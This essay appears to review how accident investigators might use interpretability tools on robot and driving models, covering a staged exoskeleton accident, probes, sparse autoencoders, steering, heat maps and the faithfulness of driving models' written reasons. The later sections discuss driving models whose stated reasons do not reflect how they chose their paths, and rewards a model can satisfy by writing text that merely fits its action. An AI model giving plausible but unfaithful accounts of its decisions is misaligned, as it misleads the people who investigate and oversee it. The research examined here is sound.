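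"Low" seems right, and the muscle data might not have raised it much. The recorder measured only the elbows, and a man can shove someone with his shoulders and body weight while his elbows stay at the same angle. A shove can also last just half a second and fall between two readings.

The investigators were much more confident about the cause of Paul's injury. Every value in the log dropped to zero when he fell, and they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost all power. They were right, as the organisers had disconnected it. The great advantage of a staged accident is that the organisers know the true cause and can check the investigators' conclusion against it, which nobody can do in a real investigation.

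The log was weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests, though. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence", but they also report that the debriefing led to a recommendation for a "heartbeat", a regular signal that the robot is on and working, because zeros could equally mean that the recorder had failed. That was a realistic worry, since the recorder had already lost a third of its fields that day. The testimony made a power failure the better explanation, because Paul described a robot that had stopped responding and the paramedic found it too stiff to move.

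For safety, the organisers had cut the power when Paul was not moving a box, but the investigators concluded that it had failed while he was lifting one. The last torque readings before the zeros might have shown whether he was. The investigators also do not seem to have established why the power failed. In a real case that would be the next thing to find out, especially since the scuffle might have damaged a cable.

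Even so, their recommendations were sensible. Coworkers should keep a minimum distance from the wearer, and a manager's instruction to stop work should be binding. The exoskeleton should not freeze under load if the power fails, which makes it another example of a machine that is not made safe by cutting the power. It should also warn the wearer if the muscle sensors stop working, a recommendation that came from the unplanned fault.

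The investigators also had trouble reading the log. The 2020 framework had called for a team of five, including independent experts on robot hardware and software and on human-robot interaction. This team had two people and no exoskeleton expert. They asked for a tool to plot the values or play them back, and thought they should have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions. They also saw a risk in reading it first, because a log is persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

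If the team had that much trouble with 12 columns of numbers, they would not be able to use the activations of a learned policy without help, though the exercise did not test this. The staged failure also involved no robot decision for them to explain. They had to find out that the exoskeleton had stopped working, which is much easier than finding out why a working robot made the wrong movement.

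## Interpretability experiments on robot policies

The investigators in the exoskeleton exercise had trouble with a log of 12 values a second, and a vision-language-action model computes far more. π0.5, an open model from the company Physical Intelligence, divides its camera images into 768 patches and computes 2,048 numbers, called activations, for each patch in each of the 18 layers that process images and text. That makes about 28 million activations for a single moment. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that saving the activations from just one of those layers for 2,000 recordings of a robot arm would take about 3.5 terabytes. An investigator who had the network's weights and inputs could recompute the activations instead, but it is harder to find out what they mean and which of them affected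 the action.

Most of these experiments use LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm does tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Its tasks come in four sets of ten. In the "goal" set, all ten tasks share one scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. The "object" set varies the object to pick up, the "spatial" set varies where objects are, and the last set contains longer tasks.

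### Reading and changing activations

Suppose that *h* is the list of activations in one layer at one moment. A linear probe calculates the probability that some fact is true, such as "gripper closed":

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

To compute *w*·*h*, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers run the policy on many scenes where they know whether the fact is true, and adjust *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 when it is true and close to 0 when it is false. With two activations of 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and *b* = −1, *w*·*h* + *b* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.82. The policy itself never uses *w* or *b*, so a good probe is evidence only about the second of the five questions, what the system registered.

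A sparse autoencoder turns *h* into a list of features, *z*, and tries to rebuild *h* from them:

*z* = TopK(*E*(*h* − *c*)) and *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

*E* and *D* are tables of trained weights, *c* is a trained offset, and TopK keeps the *k* largest features and sets the others to zero. In Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, the usual setting for π0.5 kept 64 features out of 8,192. Training reduces this loss:

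*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *a*‖*r* − *r̂*‖²

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, *r* is the part of *h* that the active features did not reconstruct, and *r̂* is an approximation of *r* built from features that have stopped activating, which gives those features a training signal. The second term has a small weight, *a* = 1/32. The loss does not reward a feature for having a meaning or for affecting the robot, and Swann and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that each feature represents one concept.

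To intervene while the policy runs, researchers can blend in activations recorded in another run, *h*ₛ, or add a chosen direction, *v*:

*h*′ = (1 − *α*)*h* + *αh*ₛ or *h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The rest of the network continues from *h*′, and the researchers compare the resulting movement with what the robot would otherwise have done. Adding a direction this way is called steering.

### Steering speed and height

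*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) steered robots by setting the activations of chosen neurons, the individual units inside a layer. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the layer's output. Because these models are built from language models, the researchers could work out which words each neuron's list makes more likely. They picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons whose words suggested "fast" or "slow" and held those neurons' activations at a constant value.

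The simulation experiments used OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the ten long LIBERO tasks, with ten rollouts per task for each setting. The arm moved on average 28% further per step with the "fast" neurons held on than with the "slow" ones, though the effect ranged from slightly negative to large across settings. Holding on the "up" neurons in the early layers alone had almost no effect, while holding on those in the late layers had nearly as much effect as holding them on in all layers.

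Häon and colleagues also tested a real arm, a UR5, running π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5. It moved a toy penguin in one task and a toy seal in another, with ten rollouts for each variant. Steering with "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and with "slow" neurons the smallest movements, but "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have represented its ordinary movement as high and fast. In the speed test, they calculated the steered actions but executed only the unsteered ones, so that every variant received the same images. The arm therefore never carried out the slowed movements, and the test could not show whether the effect would last once slower movement changed the camera images.

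These results help answer the third question, why the robot acted as it did, but only in general terms. Pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster, but the investigators in Katy still needed a record that the driver had pressed it. Similarly, an investigator of a robot that moved too fast would need evidence that the "fast" neurons were unusually active before the accident, and that the arm would have moved more slowly if they had not been.

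### Information that is present but unused

Grant and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, on five vision-language-action models and one smaller policy that takes no instructions. In the best-known result, a classifier using activations from one late layer of π0.5 identified the kind of instruction the model had received 99.3% of the time. Yet the robot seemed to do equally well with the right instruction, the wrong one or none. In a workshop abstract, they concluded that "the language pathway is read but not used".

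If a learned policy had been loading the fixtures in the welding cell where Wanda Holbrook died, a probe might have read "person at the fixture" from its activations almost perfectly. The arm might still have reached in, because nothing in the calculation of its movement depended on that information. An investigator who treated the probe as proof that the robot "knew" would have established that the information was present (the second question) but only guessed that the robot used it (the third).

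The warning is sound, but later versions of the study undermine the example. The figures changed considerably:

| | Workshop abstract | Earlier full version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Over 25,000 | Over 394,000 | Over 420,000 |
| Accuracy in telling instructions apart (π0.5) | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| π0.5 success with no instruction, object tasks | No detectable change | 77.0% (77.4% with the right one) | 31.6% (about 90%) |
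| π0.5 success with no instruction, goal tasks | No detectable change | 80.0% (83.3%) | 5.8% (about 90%) |

The earlier full version is inconsistent, since another of its tables gives 0% for goal tasks without an instruction. The latest figures are more credible because they come from 500 rollouts per task set and agree with a separate batch of 50. They are also plausible, since a robot facing a scene with ten possible goals is unlikely to pick the right one without an instruction. The 99.3% is not very surprising either. The instruction is one of the network's inputs, so activations should differ between instructions.

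The researchers conclude that π0.5 needs an object's name to start the task but does not use it to decide where to reach, and this narrower claim may still hold. When they changed only the name, the arm's final position did not change detectably in 220 rollouts on object tasks or 180 on goal tasks. The evidence is weakest for spatial tasks, which had only 60 rollouts and a result close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

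A newer experiment by Grant and colleagues provides much better evidence about how the instruction matters. They replaced it with meaningless filler words of the same length and then edited the activations in one early layer. On the ten goal tasks, π0.5 completed the chosen task in:

- 139 of 150 rollouts with the true instruction;
- 12 of 150 with the filler;
- 113 of 150 with the filler and one added direction, calculated from the difference between the two;
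- 6 of 150 with a random direction of the same size;
- 2 of 150 with a direction taken from another task.

The last two make the result convincing because they rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have set the robot moving. But the researchers tried layers 9 and 13 without success before finding that layers 2 and 5 worked. An investigator who had stopped after the first two attempts could have concluded that the instruction had no influence on the robot. The method also failed on OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs movements as continuous numbers. That model completed 8 of 30 rollouts with the best edit, compared with 6 with the filler alone.

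### Reaching for where the object used to be

π0.5 has two connected parts. The first processes the images and the instruction, and the second, called the action expert, calculates the movement. Grant and colleagues recorded the action expert's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot was doing another. In 99.6% of 1,968 rollouts, the robot's movements were closer to the first task than to the one it was supposed to be doing. It reached for the place where the first task's object would have been.

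The figure is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers replaced the output of the action expert's last two layers, and at that point the network has nearly finished calculating the movement. Replacing everything there is not far from playing back a recorded movement, so it would be strange if the robot did anything else. Partial doses are more informative. Using the blending formula on seven pairs of tasks, with five rollouts per dose, they found:

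| Share of recorded activations (*α*) | Rollouts that followed the recorded task | Rollouts that completed the instructed task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
| 0.5 | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| 0.75 | 35 of 35 | 5 of 35 |
| 1 | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

At a quarter dose of the recorded activations, the robot failed the instructed task almost half the time but seldom switched to the recorded task. At a half dose, it switched almost every time. Random activations of the same size also disrupted the instructed task, but in 200 rollouts the robot's movements were no closer to the recorded task than chance.

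For other models, the result depends on how the researchers count. The earlier version reports that 99.8% of rollouts with the X-VLA model followed the recorded task. The latest version gives 52.8% when it includes near-ties. For GR00T N1.5, a model designed for humanoid robots, the corresponding figures are 57.0% and 6.7%, though they come from different numbers of rollouts.

Grant and colleagues infer that π0.5 has learned movements tied to positions in the workspace and does not properly check where the object is now. The best evidence for this comes from tests of the robot's behaviour. When other researchers moved the objects, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. On one long task, the robot failed with all 25 starting layouts in a consecutive series, but succeeded with 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in the series on either side. An investigator could run tests like these without examining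 the network's internals, and they would probably be the best first step after a robot had reached without hesitation into the wrong place. The activation experiments give some information about where in the network the fault lies, which matters to whoever has to repair it.

### Tracing a behaviour to a training demonstration

Swann and colleagues offer a possible way to answer the fourth question, where a behaviour came from. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from π0.5 and OpenVLA and found that most features responded to particular training demonstrations.

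They first labelled 15 features by hand as "general" and 15 as "memorised". A general feature switches on briefly in many recordings, for example whenever the gripper closes on something. A memorised one stays on through most of a recording and is active in only a few. They then trained a simple classifier on four measurements, including the share of recordings in which the feature was active and how long it stayed on, and applied it to the rest. This was the result for one layer of each model:

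| Model and recordings | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO (40 tasks) | 2,044 | 32 | 98.4% |
| π0.5, DROID (1,545 tasks on real robots) | 2,046 | 104 | 94.9% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO goal tasks (10 tasks) | 1,775 | 8 | 99.5% |

Swann and colleagues also built an index of the recordings that most activate each feature. In principle, an investigator could recompute the activations from the moment of the accident, find the strongest features, look up their top recordings and watch what the human demonstrator did. If a robot had reached into a fixture past someone's hand, and the top recordings all showed a demonstrator who never paused at that point, the investigator would have a promising lead.

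The index finds recordings that resemble the accident in the network's activations, but this resemblance doesn't show that they caused the policy to act as it did. To apply the counterfactual test, the investigator would have to retrain the policy without those recordings and check whether it still reached in, which Swann and colleagues did not attempt. They also indexed only 2,000 of DROID's roughly 75,000 recordings, so a single responsible recording would most likely be missing. Before training on DROID, π0.5 had also learned from more than 10,000 hours of other robot data.

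These features may also not reflect the policy's memory. The LIBERO autoencoder had about 2,000 features to describe 1,693 recordings, many of them filmed in the same 20 or so scenes. With so little variety, the autoencoder may reduce its loss efficiently by giving a feature to each scene or small group of recordings, whatever the policy relies on. The OpenVLA test raises the same doubt. Swann and colleagues say that the recordings, which come from LIBERO's goal tasks, match the model's training, but the version they name was trained on the spatial tasks. If they did use that version, they classified 99.5% of features as "memorised" using recordings that its final training did not include. Running the same analysis on a model that had never been trained on the recordings would help to settle whether the features reflect memory.

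The researchers are cautious about the percentages and prefer to compare models. The comparison is more persuasive, since the more varied DROID recordings produced a larger share of general features. The researchers also acknowledge that the classifier labels some general features as memorised because they respond to rare events. This is a drawback for accident investigation, which mostly deals with rare events.

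Their steering experiments give better evidence that some general features affect the robot's behaviour. One feature was active when the gripper was above an object, just before a grasp. Adding its direction to π0.5's activations in three simulated tasks made the robot hover over the object without picking it up. Another feature was active while the robot carried something. Adding its direction made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one task it pushed the basket out of the way. Steering with memorised features only sometimes seemed to reproduce a recorded movement. Many features with a clear meaning had little or no predictable effect.

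### Telling failures apart and explaining one

Several groups look in activations for signs that a run will fail or has failed. They often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every failed run scores higher than every successful one. Grant and colleagues report 0.93 for a probe on π0.5's action expert and 0.97 for one on OpenVLA-OFT.

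Numbers like these can still mean many false alarms. LIBERO recordings average about 160 time steps. A monitor that checked every step and was wrong 2% of the time would give about three false warnings in each successful run, and an operator would soon start to ignore it.

A probe may also predict failure without detecting anything going wrong. In GR00T N1.5, probes predicted success with 96.4% accuracy, but they also identified the task with 100% accuracy. Some tasks are much harder than others, so a probe that identifies a hard task can score well by predicting failure. GR00T completed 97%, 99% and 75% of its rollouts in three task sets. If the probe's test runs had a similar mix, always predicting success would have been about 90% accurate.

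*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares sparse features in clean successes, in failures it attributes to "state hallucination" and in other failures. The name suggests that the robot acts as if the scene were in a different state, for example as if it were holding an object it never picked up. The paper finds some features associated with hallucination failures and others with successes.

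*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) picks out key moments in the gripper's path, groups similar ones within each task by image, robot state and timing, and looks for features linked to each group. This suits an investigation better than a score for the whole run, because an investigator usually wants to know about a particular moment, such as the start of a reach.

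But all of these methods sort runs or moments whose outcome someone already knows. An accident investigator also knows the outcome, so a probe that confirms the run was a failure adds nothing. Suppose a feature is active in 80% of hallucination failures and 5% of successes, and it was active in the accident. The feature may have caused the bad movement, a blurred image may have caused both, or the feature may have been responding to the arm already being in the wrong place. To find out whether the feature was the cause, the investigator has to switch it off in that one case and see whether the robot acts differently.

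Grant and colleagues offer rules for explaining a single failure in models with separate parts. They write that a robot that goes confidently to the wrong place probably has a fault in the action expert, while one that never commits to a movement probably has a fault in the part that processes images and instructions. They based these rules on what happened when they inserted the wrong activations into each part. Inferring the fault from the robot's behavior is risky because different faults can cause the same behavior. For example, a robot with a working action expert may go to the wrong place because somebody knocked its camera out of position. The rules could still help an investigator decide which part to test first.

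### When tools from language models mislead

Most of these methods come from research on language models. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues warn that insights from that field "do not trivially transfer" to robot policies. One reason is that anyone can read a language model's text after an intervention and judge whether it changed as expected, whereas a changed list of motor commands means little until a robot carries it out, in simulation or reality. Each action also changes the next image the policy receives.

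Researchers usually grade sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuild a model's activations, but a robot can fail when it runs on rebuilt activations that score well. Language researchers normally give the autoencoder one position in the text at a time, while robot researchers have sometimes averaged over all positions to save space. In Grant and colleagues' tests, autoencoders that worked on averages rebuilt those averages with more than 95% accuracy by the usual measure. When the researchers put the rebuilt activations back into π0.5's action expert on the long tasks, the robot succeeded in only 9 of 2,500 rollouts, compared with 1,748 when the autoencoders handled each position separately.

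That is a problem for Swann and colleagues, whose main results use averages. Grant and colleagues found that, in the part of π0.5 Swann's team studied most, rebuilt averages from the early and middle layers left the robot unable to do the task at all. The steering results from Swann's team are more reliable, because the team added a direction to the original activations instead of replacing them. But their catalogue of features leaves out information the robot needs, so an investigator who searched only that catalogue could miss the cause. On X-VLA, however, averaging worked better than using separate positions.

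The form of a policy's output also affects how well it tolerates errors in rebuilt activations. The original OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values. Small errors in the rebuilt activations made it choose the wrong values, and these mistakes accumulated over the seven choices in each movement. The robot never succeeded when the activations were rebuilt at any layer but the last. OpenVLA-OFT outputs continuous numbers, and the same approach gave 99.2% success. An investigator testing the original model could mistake damage done by the tool for evidence about the policy.

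An experiment can also lead investigators to conclude wrongly that a layer is unimportant. Some models bypass the code where researchers normally attach their intervention, so the change never reaches the robot, and the result looks the same as if the layer didn't matter. Grant and colleagues checked for this, and other investigators would have to as well.

Even a correctly placed intervention can have no effect. Across more than 15,000 combinations of concept and task, removing the features for a concept such as "bowl" made no difference in 28% of cases on the most sensitive model and 92% on the least sensitive. The network may not have used those features, or it may have stored the same information elsewhere. The counterfactual test has a familiar version of this problem when an accident has two sufficient causes, because removing either one alone changes nothing.

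### Are single neurons enough?

Recent work on language models challenges the main reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which was the belief that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that neurons are mostly understandable, and estimates that about 90% of those in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

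If this holds for robot policies, it would help investigators a lot. A sparse autoencoder needs a lot of training data, and its features depend on which data is used, as the LIBERO features may illustrate. Neurons are already in the network, so two experts examining the same weights would at least start from the same units. Häon and colleagues chose neurons partly for this reason, and their results with "slow" and "low" are modest evidence in favour.

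There are also reasons to doubt the labels given to neurons. Häon and colleagues found that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks, and that a group of neurons chosen by their associated words may combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", which an investigator would want to separate. Grant and colleagues matched the neurons in one layer of π0.5 to words and sorted about 97% of them into five categories, such as motion verbs and gripper state. Some of those labels probably come from the choice of categories, since nearly every neuron received one.

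Clean neurons would make the second question easier to answer, since an investigator could read more of what the network had registered. They would help less with the third, because a network can contain thousands of understandable neurons and the investigator would still have to find the few that caused a particular movement.

### How far this is from an accident

Almost all of these results come from simulators. The exceptions are the two toy-moving tasks on the UR5 and one pair of tasks that Grant and colleagues ran with π0.5 on another real arm, a UR10e. The tasks are short and involve bowls, mugs and tins of soup. They are a poor guide to how a policy behaves when a person leans into its workspace.

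The researchers also had advantages an investigator may lack. They used open models, so they had the weights and could intervene anywhere in the model. They had many of the training recordings. They could repeat a task hundreds of times, and Grant and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of specialised processor time. Most importantly, they usually knew what they had changed and could check their explanation against it, whereas an investigator starts with one accident and an unknown cause.

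*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) uses activation interventions to find where π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 process changes in an instruction's wording. It is, by its own account, the first systematic study of how the internal computation of such models responds to different kinds of change in the instruction.

None of these experiments used a driving policy. The same calculations would work on a driving network, which also has activations, but training a failure probe would be much harder. In LIBERO, π0.5 fails about one run in ten, so researchers can collect hundreds of failures in a day or two. Cruise estimated that serious collisions like the one in San Francisco happen at most once every 10 million miles. A developer would have to train the probe on simulated crashes or minor errors, then show that it also detects the failures that injure people.

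## Heat maps and written reasons from driving models

A manufacturer may be unable or unwilling to hand over what an investigator needs to study a driving network's activations. It can more easily supply an attribution map, usually a heat map laid over the camera image, or a sentence the model generates along with its planned path, giving a reason for that path. Anyone can read these outputs, so they can persuade people who have no way to check them.

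### How to compute a heat map

A gradient map colours each pixel according to ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*, where *f* is the braking command and *xᵢ* is the pixel's brightness. This derivative is the rate at which the command would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Software can calculate it for every pixel in a single pass backwards through the network. But the gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes. If the network has already detected a pedestrian with near-total confidence, a slightly brighter coat makes no difference to the command, so the pedestrian may look unimportant on the map even though the car would not have braked without her.

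An attention map uses weights that many networks already compute. These networks divide the image into patches, and each patch collects information from the others using weights that add up to 1. The weights are softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*), where *Q* and *K* are tables of numbers computed from the patches and *d* is the length of each row. The map adds up the weight each patch receives to show where the network collected information, but a later layer may have discarded that information.

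To make an occlusion map, a researcher hides part of the image, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. Suppose a car brakes at 4 metres per second squared for a woman on a crosswalk next to a parked van. The numbers below are invented.

| Hidden regions | Braking command | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0 |
| Woman | 3.6 | 0.16 |
| Crosswalk | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Van | 2.8 | 1.44 |
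| Woman and crosswalk | 0.5 | 12.25 |
| Woman and van | 2.4 | 2.56 |
| Crosswalk and van | 2.3 | 2.89 |
| All three | 0 | 16 |

The woman and the crosswalk matter more to the car's decision to brake than the van does, but either one is nearly enough by itself to make the car brake. Hiding only one therefore has little effect, so a researcher who hides one region at a time would wrongly conclude that the car braked mainly for the van.

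Hiding regions in combination solves this. The woman scores 7.7, the average squared change over the four rows in which she is hidden. The crosswalk scores 7.8 and the van only 5.7. But irrelevant regions no longer score zero. Even if hiding the sky never affects braking, the sky scores 4.4, the average of all eight rows, because other regions are often hidden with it. An investigator should therefore look at how far a region's score is above that average.

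### Maps that barely depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of heat map by replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, which destroyed what the classifiers had learned. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. But maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that gives cleaner pictures, barely changed, because the method mostly traced the edges of objects. A crisp outline of a pedestrian on such a map is therefore very weak evidence that the network responded to the pedestrian.

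Later tests compare the map with the network's behaviour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a measure called infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that a map predicts and the actual change. If a map implies that hiding the woman will reduce braking by 2, but braking falls by 0.4, the squared error is 2.56. Another test removes inputs in order from highest-ranked to lowest, then repeats the run in reverse order. If the map is right, the output changes early in the first run and late in the second. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies this test to text.

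A heat map that looks sensible to a person may not accurately show what the network relied on. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines training methods meant to make networks rely on the right parts of an image. Some of these methods improved the maps' plausibility much more consistently than their accuracy.

### How much a robot relies on the background

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, applied combined occlusion to π0.5, the robot model used in many of the activation experiments. They trained it further on 3,600 recordings of 18 simulated tasks, then tested it on those tasks and 23 new ones. At each chosen moment, they blurred random patches of the three camera images and measured how far the planned movement shifted, repeating this 100 times. A patch's Interventional Significance Score is the average squared shift over the runs in which that patch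 was blurred.

The simulator labels each patch as part of the robot, necessary for the task, or irrelevant, such as a wall or a shadow. The researchers took the highest-scoring patches, which together hold the top 10% of the total score, and calculated the fraction that were irrelevant. They call this the Nuisance Mass Ratio. If seven of the 20 top patches are irrelevant, the ratio is 0.35.

Zhang and colleagues ran each of the 41 tasks 25 times with each of five random seeds. The robot succeeded in 59% of trials on the familiar tasks and 24% on the new ones. Tasks with a higher ratio tended to have lower success rates (correlation −0.77). The researchers tried five cut-offs and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation, but the other four also gave negative correlations.

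The correlation may partly reflect differences between the tasks. It covers both familiar and new tasks, and a robot may both succeed more often and rely less on the background in tasks it has practised. A task with small objects also has more background in view, which raises the ratio expected by chance, and small objects may be harder to grasp. A strong correlation among the new tasks alone would be better evidence. Even then, it would only predict which tasks a robot is likely to fail, while an investigator usually needs to explain one failure.

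The study also compared its maps with attention maps and with maps of the size of each patch's internal numbers. The researchers altered irrelevant parts of 1,000 recordings and checked whether larger changes in the model's movement came with larger changes in each map. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for the study's maps, 0.49 to 0.64 for the attention maps and 0.33 to 0.47 for the size maps. The test favored the study's maps because they are calculated from changes in movement. The attention weights came from the image encoder, before the model combines images with the instruction, so they could not reflect what later parts of the model used.

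In another test, with random noise in the background, the size maps were the most stable of the three. They had also been the least accurate, which is a more recent example of the 2018 result. An expert may defend a map because it hardly varies between runs, but that doesn't show the map is right.

The same ratio would be difficult to calculate for a car, because somebody would have to decide what the car should have ignored, and that may be the very thing the parties dispute. A shadow on the wall is irrelevant to a robot closing a jar, but a shadow beside a parked van may be a driver's first sign of a child, and a queue of cars outside a school is a reason to slow down.

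### Models that write a reason before planning a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA driving model that processes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. The model generates a short text linking something in the scene to a driving decision, such as slowing for a vehicle that is braking ahead. A separate decoder then uses the text and the images to produce a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart.

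NVIDIA first trained the model on examples of such texts. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One score measured agreement between the text and the path, and NVIDIA reports that this agreement improved by 37%.

*WorkDrive* (2026), a model for roadworks, has a simpler reward:

*R* = *R*(format) × *R*(consistency)

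The second factor compares the manoeuvre stated in the text with the direction the path curves. The model generates four outputs for each scene, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the average of the four. If the path matches the text in two outputs, which score 1, and contradicts it in the other two, which score 0, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, so training favours the matching pair. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) also rewards agreement, using written rules to compare parts of the reasoning with the final manoeuvre.

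These rewards make the text describe the path more accurately, but they don't ensure that the path depends on the text. A network can earn them by learning to write a sentence that fits the path it would have chosen anyway. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that some models compute the text and the action from the same visual features, so the text may only explain the action afterwards.

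### A plausible reason and a faithful one

A reason is plausible if a person finds it sensible. It is faithful if it reflects how the network arrived at the action.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a woman crossing 25 metres ahead, and its log contains the sentence "Slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk". The path logged with that sentence has 64 points spaced one metre apart, so the car does not plan to slow down. It hits her at the 25th point, where she is walking.

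The sentence is true and sensible. It helps answer the second of the five questions, because it shows that some part of the network had enough information to produce the word "pedestrian". But it is misleading on the third question, because someone who read only the sentence might conclude that the car had commanded braking and that the brakes had failed.

Comparing the sentence with the path exposes this error. If the car had braked only because of a red light behind the woman, the comparison would not help, because the sentence would match the path but still give the wrong reason.

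Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define a strict test of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. If a researcher overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the path must turn right, and the model must have no way to recover the original path directly from the images. They prove that a faithful model's texts and actions always agree, but that agreement alone does not prove a model faithful. They distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which only has to improve the driving. An annotator compared 200 pairs of texts from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The later model often planned better paths even when its text was no better, or was worse.

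### Changing the text

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that training a model without the reasoning barely reduced its planning scores, while training without data about the car's motion and route reduced them a lot. But a model trained without reasoning may learn another way to plan, so this does not establish whether a model trained with reasoning uses it.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the written reasoning of four finished models and kept the images the same. They measured the average distance between the old and new paths, then subtracted the change that a harmless paraphrase caused. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras.

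| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

ORION was tested on a different set of scenes from the other three models. Rewriting its decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. AutoVLA responded more when its text was removed than when the text was replaced with a false version. Alpamayo 1.5, a later NVIDIA model, responded to the content of its text, but only a fifth as much as it did to losing its cameras. Losing the cameras is a severe standard for comparison, and the effect of the text may still matter on a road, since the difference at the end of the path averaged 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane.

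According to Manalu and colleagues, the public version of Alpamayo-R1 did not receive the reinforcement learning that NVIDIA's paper describes. Investigators therefore can't assume that a published result applies to the version that was in the car.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran similar tests in CARLA, an open driving simulator. As a control, they put each model's own text back through the editing software and found no change at all. ORION's text affects its path, but not through its meaning. When they inserted a text that ORION had produced while braking, its predicted position after three seconds moved back by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order moved it back 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts", repeated over and over, moved it back 0.85 metres.

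The developers' paper, *ORION* (2025), presented examples in which the path follows the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues also found that ORION's text and actions agreed more often than Alpamayo's. They attribute this to ORION's text and path responding separately to the same images. An investigator who judged the models by agreement alone would therefore have wrongly trusted ORION over Alpamayo.

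Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, a false statement about a stopped car made it travel 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues then put a real obstacle on the road. With its own text, the car always stopped. When they kept inserting a statement that the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a parked car every time.

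A faithful text can still be unsafe, because an error in it can change how the vehicle drives. But the simulator's images look different from the real footage NVIDIA trained the model on. This probably made the model rely more on the text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of the effects as an upper limit.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, seem to contradict them. Alpamayo 1.5's path did not change when they swapped in texts that prescribed conflicting behaviour, but they tried this on only one scene. The three studies are compatible if the text matters most when the images are unclear or unfamiliar. Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between how well 13 models answered questions about causes in a scene and how accurately they planned. With only 13 models, the true correlation could be moderately strong in either direction.

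### Comparing the text with the scene and the path

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that each text had mentioned, such as a truck, from the image and ran the models again. The new texts never mentioned the missing object, which is good evidence that the original mention depended on the image. But the new path did not always match the new text.

Manalu and colleagues then counted how often a model's path ended on the side stated in its text. AutoVLA's did so in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset, and Alpamayo 1.5's in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. The second figure may be too low. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a car whose text stated that it would move slightly left to avoid a trash bin. The car did move left within its lane, but the road curved right, so its path ended 6.6 metres to the right of its original heading. Manalu and colleagues appear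 to have judged direction without allowing for the curve of the road.

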